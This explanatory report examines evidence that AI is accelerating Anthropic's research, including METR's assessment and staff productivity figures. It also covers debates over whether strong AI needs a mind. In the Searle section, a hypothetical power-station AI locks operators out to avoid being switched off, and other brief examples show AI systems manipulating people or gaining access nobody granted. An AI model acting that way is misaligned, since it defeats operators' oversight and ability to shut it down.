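METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the first acceleration in late 2025. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

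If progress has doubled and 80 per cent of the increase is due to AI, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. This could still satisfy Anthropic's policy, which requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. People who quote METR's factor of two as AI's own contribution slightly overstate it.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training with full autonomy, though researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot examine the reasoning behind this finding because Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks from the published version.

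Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR writes that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

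Readers can therefore judge the AECI figures for themselves, but they have to take the 80 per cent largely on trust. There are reasons to trust METR. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR needs the companies' permission to do such studies, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

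### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as they stood in mid-July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research. The public version of the risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. In that version, Anthropic wrote that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the company might plausibly have passed two overall. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

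In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its assessment, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. However, Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so which side of the threshold an estimate falls on should carry little weight.

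Anthropic's public position changed quickly between 26 October and 10 November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared the successive versions of its prospectus with the other documents:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
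| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | The company has met the threshold, judging by what it expects of future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic does not claim to have met the threshold by the replacement route, since Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing its researchers.

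Ajeya Cotra had reached a stronger conclusion four days before the last filing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already, based on progress that has taken place. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. The case is reasonable if one accepts METR's central estimate and its baseline. It is much weaker if the true rate is 1.4, or if Anthropic's fastest earlier progress was well above the average that METR used.

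Anthropic has a good argument for deciding on expectations, because faster research shows up in a benchmark trend only after the resulting models exist, and a company that waited for proof would take its precautions late. But outsiders cannot check a private forecast as they can a past trend. Zinner observes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects. The policy's second route is therefore operational for Anthropic and, with special access, for METR, while anyone else has to decide whether to believe the company.

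### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps.

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Researchers improve algorithms, while growth in training compute mostly depends on buying computers. Doubling overall progress through algorithms alone means that algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which matches the formula above with s between one half and two thirds. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
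2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, so that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing. If computing for experiments grows as it would have anyway, making algorithms improve 3 times as fast takes 3² = 9 times the labour. A factor of 2 takes 4 times the labour.
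3. **Allowing for harder ideas.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour just to keep up the new pace. Since Anthropic hires people at roughly the old rate, AI has to supply the growing difference. After several months of faster progress, Cotra puts the speed-up needed at perhaps 10 times.

This example of the third step uses invented numbers and leaves out computing. At the old pace, a company had to double its research labour every year to keep progress steady. At twice that pace, it meets two years' worth of added difficulty in one, so it has to quadruple its labour. If hiring still only doubles its labour, the speed-up from AI has to double during the year, for example from 5 times to 10.

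Cotra's tenfold speed-up means that each researcher gets through ten days' thinking, coding and reading in one day. Ten researchers working together for a day usually achieve less than that, because they have to divide the work and keep one another informed.

Small changes in the starting value make a large difference to the final result, because the second step squares the result of the first. The next table applies the first two steps to several values from METR's range, assuming that algorithms normally supply half of all progress and that AI labour causes all of the acceleration.

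| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 3 | 9 times |
| 3 | 5 | 25 times |

Squaring in the second step also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. If labour mattered more, with an exponent of 0.7, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times the labour. If it mattered less, with an exponent of 0.3, it would take 21 times the labour. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of how easily labour can replace computing do not rule out either case. If labour and computing must be used in nearly fixed proportions, extra labour alone cannot explain METR's result.

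Cotra also treats a doubling in the rate of progress on a benchmark index as a doubling in the growth rate of effective compute. This holds if equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of effective compute. It could fail if Anthropic had recently put more effort into the kinds of tasks in the index.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. The reasoning does show that if AI has doubled a company's overall progress, its effect on the researchers' work would be larger, though not how much larger. This makes it less surprising that staff report enormous gains while METR measures a factor of two, but it doesn't show that the staff's figures are right.

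### Why staff reports are a poor guide

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds the close match with the calculation striking. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Both numbers are so uncertain that their agreement should add little to our confidence in either. A few extreme answers could also produce an average of about 12. If nine people answer 2 and one answers 100, the average is 11.8.

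A well-known trial that METR ran in early 2025 shows that such reports can be wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 experienced programmers a total of 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

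The finding that AI slowed people down is out of date. It comes from a test of early-2025 tools with programmers who knew their projects unusually well. The gap between the programmers' beliefs and their measured speed is still useful evidence that experts can misjudge how fast they work, even on tasks they have just finished.

By the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had newer data on software developers that pointed towards a speed-up, but the experiment had become harder to run. Many programmers did not submit tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with these missing tasks, which would make the measured speed-up too small, the opposite of the error a survey can make.

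In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people calibrate such answers badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

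Even an honest and accurate answer may be about the wrong quantity. Someone who says "four times faster" may be thinking only of the tasks they hand to the model. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a precise meaning to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. For the claim to be true, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were giving this much help.

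People also take on different work when AI makes it quicker to do. One researcher told METR that they used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Suppose a researcher goes from one experiment a week to ten. The nine extra experiments had not seemed worth two days' work before, so they are presumably less promising than the first, and the researcher learns less than ten times as much.

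Counting what people produce doesn't rely on their memory, but it doesn't measure how much the output is worth. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. If research depended equally on code and on other work, as Cotra assumes for labour and computing, eight times the code would multiply output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output only doubles. Kwa presents the estimate as a personal view and says that others at METR disagree.

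Anthropic also measures the share of model research that Claude leads, which it put at 26 per cent in September. ABC News explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. If that part of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. But supervision takes time, and AI also helps with work it does not lead, so the actual speedup could be lower or higher.

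| Quantity | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at one's own work | 12 times | Staff polls |
| Code added per day | 8 times | Company records |
| Researchers' output | More than 2 times | Kwa's calculation from code |
| Labour needed to double progress | About 10 times | Cotra's calculation from METR's estimate |
| Improvement of models | About 2 times | METR's judgement from benchmarks, records and interviews |

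Each of these numbers measures something different, so they do not contradict one another. Only the last row directly concerns Anthropic's threshold for acceleration. The figure in that row was also higher than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so scepticism about staff reports can also lead to estimates that are too low.

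### Testing the choice of experiments

Polls and counts of lines of code don't measure how good AI is at deciding what to try next, which matters a great deal when computers for experiments are scarce. A direct test could give a model and several human experts the same open-ended research tasks. Each would design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The same coding agent would run the experiments for all of them, so that a model couldn't do well merely by writing better code.

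The tester could then compare how much computing the model and the experts needed to reach equally good results. The outcome would also depend on the human standard chosen. Beating the best human attempt on every task is harder than beating any one expert, since different experts may do best on different tasks.

If a model did well, some of what Cotra's calculation counts as a tenfold increase in labour might be better use of computers. Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast. On Cotra's assumptions, this takes 2.5² = 6.25 times the labour if experiments are no better chosen than before. If AI also got twice as much out of the same computing, the labour needed would fall to 6.25/2, or about 3.1 times. Using a test result this way assumes that an advantage on the test tasks carries over to a company's whole research programme.

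That assumption may be too generous. A company's own researchers may choose experiments better than outside experts would, particularly in projects they have worked on for years, and they already have AI to advise them. The company's most expensive decisions also concern large training runs, which take weeks or months to produce results. A more realistic test would have a model choose experiments for some research teams while others chose their own, give both groups equal computing power, and compare the improvements they had found after several months.

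## Would such systems matter without a human-like mind?

A model that chooses good experiments speeds up research whether or not it understands them. The same could be true of strong AI in general if three premises hold:

1. The historical significance of a technology lies in its effects.
2. Its effects depend on what it does and how people use it.
3. A machine could do the things that matter without human-like thought and without consciousness.

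Strong AI, understood as a level of ability, could therefore change history without a human-like mind. Ability alone does not guarantee this, because even a highly capable machine has no effects if its owners never switch it on.

### Submarines and natural selection

The best-known slogan for this argument comes from *The threats to computing science*, a 1984 conference speech in which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, but that doesn't affect a submarine's ability to cross an ocean or sink a ship.

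Dijkstra was complaining that Turing and other founders had confused people about the subject matter of computing, not predicting powerful machines. He went on to ridicule the belief that machines can do whatever people can, only better and more cheaply. His submarine comparison supports the modest claim that the choice of word makes no difference. Some differences between a submarine and a fish do matter, since a submarine cannot feed itself or heal a damaged hull. If machines lack something that human thinking provides, this might also limit what they can do, and the comparison doesn't show whether it does.

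Natural selection is a better test case because it has produced things that look like the work of an intelligent designer. Small inherited differences arise by chance, those that help organisms reproduce become more common, and over many generations this process has produced eyes and wings. Nothing in the process understands optics or flight. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, by the philosopher Dennett, quotes an 1868 critic who summed up Darwin's theory as the claim that, to make a perfect machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett thinks Darwin was right, and sees the same idea in Turing's work, because a computer can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

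So design doesn't require a designer who understands it. But natural selection took hundreds of millions of years, and a process that slow would be useless for designing a vaccine. The argument about machines therefore also requires evidence that they can solve new problems quickly.

### Searle's case against Bostrom

In October 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warns that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Searle accepted that behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly an aeroplane, nobody need care whether it is conscious. He argued that a threat is different:

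1. The danger that Bostrom describes is a machine that sets out on its own to destroy us.
2. To set out to do something, a machine must have real motives.
3. Only conscious beings have real motives.
4. Computers that merely run programs are not conscious.

Searle concluded that this danger is not real. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as writing that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". But Searle could easily imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill everyone in sight, according to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

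The second step is the weak one, because "motive" and "goal" have two meanings. A person with a goal usually wants something, but engineers also say that a system has a goal if it selects actions that lead to a certain outcome and switches to other actions when something gets in the way. A chess program has no desires, but it still moves its queen out of danger and finds another attack when its opponent blocks one, so a system without desires can still resist attempts to stop it.

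Suppose a company lets an AI system run its power stations and scores it on how much electricity it supplies. The system cannot supply any once the operators switch it off. If it can predict this and is able to change the operators' passwords, its search for a high score may lead it to lock them out. It could do this without hating the operators or feeling anything. Whether real systems will behave like this depends on their training, abilities and safeguards, and researchers can investigate it without settling whether the systems are conscious.

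Hibbard likewise argues that the danger lies in behaviour, and that many of the risks do not involve malice. For example, a machine that seeks people's approval might get it by altering the people. People competing with one another may also use powerful machines carelessly. Chalmers had already set aside Searle's kind of objection in 2010 by measuring intelligence only by a system's outputs and its tendencies to produce them. On that measure, a superintelligence may have no inner life, but the conclusion that one is coming is still important.

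Searle supported his view by comparing a spell checker with human thought. In the discussion that Forumite (2022) started with *Searle vs Bostrom*, a commenter called rgb objected that this comparison does not rule out a computer system with psychological states. A spell checker is also a poor model of the machines that worried Bostrom, because it doesn't look for another way to reach an outcome when someone blocks the first.

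Searle also relied on a distinction between simulating a thing and duplicating it. A computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, while an artificial heart does, and he thought AI was like the model. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't hold when the product is information. A program that simulates a mathematician writing a proof produces a proof, and one that simulates a thief emptying a bank account will empty the account if someone connects it to the bank.

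In The Hedgehog Review, Ned O'Gorman objects that even an artificial heart duplicates only one aspect of a real one, since it doesn't skip a beat in a moment of terror. The argument that such systems matter because of their effects still holds for a partial copy, provided the copy includes the part that has those effects.

### Competence without understanding

Another objection is that a machine without understanding can handle only problems like those it has seen. If so, machines without minds probably could not do science or invent things.

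Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* that language models fall short of any intelligence because they "do not know anything" and merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols. This claim is about what happens inside the models. Predicting that they will fail also requires assuming that computing likely symbols cannot solve a problem that nobody has solved before, and that assumption can be tested.

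The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are strong evidence that AI systems can matter without a human-like mind. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof also covers a more general version of the conjecture. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four checks, which finished the next day without errors. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker also accepted the proof. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000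 lines.

Claude cannot have copied a complete proof from its training text, because none existed. A defender of the objection can fairly point out that Alpöge guided the work, and that Lean rejects any invalid step, so a system could make countless mistakes and keep only what passed. But a checker only removes errors. Something still has to propose steps worth checking, and blind guessing would almost never produce even one page of a valid proof in advanced mathematics. Either Claude supplied those steps without understanding them, in which case new problems do not always require understanding, or it did understand them, and Landgrebe and Smith are wrong about the models. In both cases, it is hard to maintain that current AI is useless on new problems in mathematics.

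People's understanding still affects how much the proof matters. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the original proof as unreadable to humans. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, but version 2 of the guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove. Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem, but much of a great proof's influence usually comes from methods that others apply elsewhere, and they or their AI systems first have to extract those methods.

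Success in mathematics is also weaker evidence of ability in work that no computer can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks with a verifiable answer and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The rejections are evidence that the agents could not yet do such research unaided, but they do not show that a lack of understanding was the reason, since reviewers also reject many papers by people who understand their subject.

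Machines also make mistakes that people would not make, and these can matter more than the same number of human mistakes. Suppose a clerk and a program each process 1,000 invoices and get 20 wrong. All the clerk's errors are in the 100 invoices in foreign currencies, so a supervisor can catch them by checking those. The program's errors are scattered, and one of them pays a supplier a sum equal to the supplier's telephone number. The supervisor has to check all 1,000 invoices. The program is as accurate as the clerk but needs ten times as much checking, which may cost more than the program saves.

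The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and others to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. A system that is usually right may still be too erratic to handle a company's payments unsupervised.

Odd failures limit where people can use a technology, but the technology can still be important. Early steam boilers sometimes exploded, a danger that horses did not pose. Engineers added safety valves, inspectors examined the boilers, and steam power still transformed industry. How much a machine's failures reduce its effects depends partly on the machine and partly on whether people can add safeguards like these.

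### AI as normal technology

Critics who accept that machines can do impressive things without a mind may still doubt that these abilities will have large effects soon. The most influential statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that it will spread through society as earlier technologies did. The word does not mean minor, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

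The path from AI research to everyday use can be divided into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns these into products, and adoption is the decision to use them. People and organisations then have to change how they work, which can take decades. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program, for example, has to train its staff, connect the program to its records and decide who is responsible for errors. A better model does not remove most of these tasks.

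In *AGI is not a milestone*, also from 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to definitions of AGI by contrasting AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders knew they had succeeded when it exploded, and its use had immediate consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to bring neither such clear proof of success nor immediate consequences. In their view, no level of ability has special significance, and a company could meet somebody's definition of AGI without any sudden change in the economy.

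Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability (how well a system solves the tasks it is given) from power (what it can change in the world). Their example is the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which starts with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems and then adds ordering materials and directing people. A system has this kind of power only if someone gives it access to money, equipment or staff. They argue that people can refuse that access however able the system becomes, and that companies have business reasons to insist on oversight.

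The distinction is useful, but the two are not independent. A system that is good at breaking into computers can gain access that nobody granted, and one that is good at persuasion may talk someone into granting it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the right answer to such dangers is strong safeguards, not a limit on capability. They may be right, but the safeguards then have to improve as fast as the systems do.

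One objection to OpenAI's charter definition is that outperforming people at most valuable work is a state of the world, not a property of an AI system. A medical researcher, for instance, has to run experiments on people, and society will not let an AI do that freely, so no AI could do the whole job, whatever its abilities. The objection is right about the effects an AI can have, but restricting a system's use does not make it less able.

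### Replies to the normal technology view

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, and do it better. If it will, it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will remain for people, whether or not the AI has consciousness or motives. On this view, the comparison with electricity fails because electricity could not train staff, redesign a factory or manage other machines. An AI that could do all of this could take over much of the work that slowed the spread of earlier technologies.

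That is a serious objection to relying on history, though people would keep some jobs where the law or customers required a person, or where a machine cost too much. An AI that could help with adoption would also need permission to do so. It might write a hospital's new procedures in an afternoon, but the staff, insurers and regulator would still have to accept them.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* questions the label "normal". In an interview, Narayanan described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. Systems that could advise on such decisions would be hard to distinguish from AGI, even if people kept the final say, so the disagreement is less about AI's future abilities than the label suggests. A longer reply, *AI is not Normal Technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, but that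 is not evidence that it is false.

The argument that AI will have slow effects is weakest where few people have to adopt it. AI developers can use it in their own research immediately, and Alpöge obtained a proof with Claude without any change in how universities work. A single user may also be enough to cause large harm, even though large benefits often require millions of users. For example, a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital has approved the technology.

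Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the "AI as normal technology" framework applies unless there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better design could not remove them. One example would be a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. But such limits can change. Kapoor and colleagues ask how far computer simulation and new rules could speed up drug testing, and they treat finding a bottleneck as the start of the analysis.

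### Much more code, a few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how far gains in ability turn into finished products. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, using records of when each started using AI tools. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

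The table shows output after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code as someone types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the project.

| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
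| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to "weak links". People still review code, decide what to build and prepare releases, and having a machine write more code does not make them much faster at these tasks.

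Their model uses an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which means that the two are poor substitutes. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows what this implies:

Y = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³)/2)^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished output, A is the amount of code and H is the amount of human review, and all three start at 1. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21 per cent, while doubling review as well doubles output. Ten times as much code with no extra review raises output by 26 per cent, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it no further.

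The last result is important for the dispute with theahura. The study is evidence that gains shrink when people do the later stages, but it cannot show what would happen if AI did those stages too. Demirer and colleagues say the future effect depends partly on whether AI does them.

The number of releases may also understate the gain, because each release now contains about twice as many commits as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Some of these may be improvements that users would notice. But the researchers found no sign of greater use in four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users.

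The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. Either way, part of the limit is that customers have only so many hours a day to spend on apps. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without attracting any public users. It also covers only the software industry, where AI tools are most advanced, so the figures may not apply to law or medicine. For software, at least, it is good evidence that a large rise in what AI can do need not produce an equally large rise in what people get from it.

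### Transformative AI

Some researchers define advanced AI by its effects rather than its abilities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not mention minds, and a system could meet it while being worse than people at many things. An AI that could only design cheap, clean power stations might qualify, though it would fail every test of general ability.

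This definition captures what many people care about, but we can confirm that a system meets it only in hindsight. *AGI is not a milestone* puts average annual growth during the Industrial Revolution below 3 per cent. Growth of 2 per cent a year makes an economy about seven times as large after a century, but in any single year it could result from a good harvest. Someone living at the time could not have known from one year's figures that the growth would continue. If AI has similar effects, historians will be able to date its arrival more confidently than the people who lived through it.

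Whether a system meets the definition also depends on how people use it. If one country banned an AI system and another rebuilt its industries around the same system, it would be transformative only in the second. Even there, economists might disagree about how much of the change was due to AI and how much to cheaper energy or better government.

Many writers therefore use the term for AI that *could* cause such a transition if people used it widely. This lets them apply the term before a transition happens, but they have to rely on a forecast instead of an observation. Narayanan and theahura could agree on every test result for a system and still disagree about whether it was transformative, because they disagree about how quickly society can change. In their 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about shares of paid tasks that AI could do. These shares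 are easier to define than a transition but do not guarantee one.

An ability can give people a reason to act before it has any large effect. If a system can find serious flaws in widely used software, the makers of that software should repair them now, without waiting to see whether AI becomes as historically important as steam power. Signs of recursive self-improvement would also be a reason to act early. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early-warning systems for it, which definitions of AGI do not provide.

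### Drexler's collection of services

People who discuss strong AI usually imagine a single system with many abilities. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of specialised services could have the same effects. He called this idea comprehensive AI services.

The argument starts from the premise that customers usually want a particular job done. One service translates a contract, another designs a bridge, and another checks the design. Each has a definite task, a budget and a time limit, and stops when it has finished. Building new AI services also consists of tasks, such as collecting data, writing code and testing the result, so other services could take these over. The collection of services would then be general as a whole, even if no single service was, because it could develop new services to meet demand for new kinds of work.

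Such a collection could also improve recursively as a whole, like a laboratory, without any system rewriting itself. Neither an intelligence explosion nor the automation of most work would then require a single agent with long-term goals of its own. Drexler thought people could get the benefits of superintelligence this way while avoiding some of the dangers of such an agent.

One difficulty is that useful work often requires coordinating jobs as well as doing them. Someone building a house has to notice that the new kitchen plan conflicts with the plumbing and that the delay will upset the neighbours. People could do this coordinating, but they would then become the weak link that Demirer and colleagues found in software. If a service does it over months, with authority over the other services, it begins to look like the single agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. Customers may also prefer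 an agent that takes charge of a whole project, because they wouldn't have to divide it into jobs themselves.

AI has developed only partly as he expected since 2019. He expected a set of narrow systems to suffice, but companies now use one general model for translation, programming and much else. Yet they often run many copies of the model on limited tasks with separate instructions, which resembles a set of services. Whichever design prevails, his argument shows that a definition requiring one unified system, such as Metaculus's, could remain unmet while machines did most of the world's work. The definition of full automation of labour avoids this problem because it allows a different machine for each job.

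### Where a mind does matter

Whether a machine has a mind makes a large difference to its moral status, that is, whether people owe it anything for its own sake. On a widely held view, a being that can suffer has moral status however limited its abilities, and intelligence alone is not enough. On this view, deleting a machine that felt nothing would not wrong it, even if it could prove great theorems.

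The possibility that machines could suffer complicates the premise that significance lies in effects. Ten billion AI workers might cure diseases and run factories while feeling nothing, or do the same work while suffering all day. An economic historian would record the same output in both cases, but the second would be one of the greatest moral disasters in history. If their suffering counts as an effect, a future with conscious machines may be far more significant than one without them. The argument still succeeds, because it claims only that machines without minds could be significant enough to change history.

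Good performance in tests would not show whether a system had a mind. Chalmers holds that a system that duplicates a person's internal computational structure, not just the outputs, would also duplicate the important aspects of the mind. On this view, a sufficiently exact simulation of a brain would have moral status. Searle would disagree, because he holds that running a program is never enough for a mind. Whether it is acceptable to make the simulation do office work without rest depends on which of them is right, even though the dispute has little bearing on how well it could do the work.

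Responsibility is the other exception. If a hospital's AI system orders a fatal dose, the harm is the same whether or not the system meant it, but blame depends on the system's mind, because most accounts of blame require that the culprit could understand what it was doing and why it was wrong. Searle's point about malice applies here. If the machine had no real motives, it did not commit murder, and investigators should turn to the people who designed, sold and supervised it.

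Legal liability applies more widely than blame. Courts already hold companies liable, although few people think a company is conscious, and some laws make the owner of a dangerous thing pay for the harm it causes without proof of intent. A country could likewise make an AI system liable for damages, provided the system had money to pay them. This would help compensate victims but would not settle whether anyone had done wrong.

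O'Gorman thinks the habit of treating computers as if they believed and desired things is more dangerous than the arrival of truly intelligent machines. One danger is that it lets people avoid responsibility. Dijkstra complained in 1984 that banks refused their customers reasonable services, saying that "the computer won't let them do it". Someone at the bank, not the computer, had decided what the program would allow, and the customer needed to speak to that person.

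## Judging a claim that strong AI has arrived

In September 2026, two of the most powerful people in the AI industry said that AGI was here, referring to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Neither gave a definition or a test, so anyone who wanted to check their claims first had to work out what would count as evidence.

### What people said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that a journalist then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, and that Brockman answered that the term was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". In an interview that the AGI Society quotes, he said more directly,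 "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents. If he was right then, AGI did not arrive with Astra's release. Nvidia also profits from excitement about AI. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and has 400,000 more coming. This financial interest doesn't make Huang's claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence.

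Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists three different answers from OpenAI's executives about how close the company is to AGI: by the end of the year, 80 per cent of the way, and Brockman's spiritual concept.

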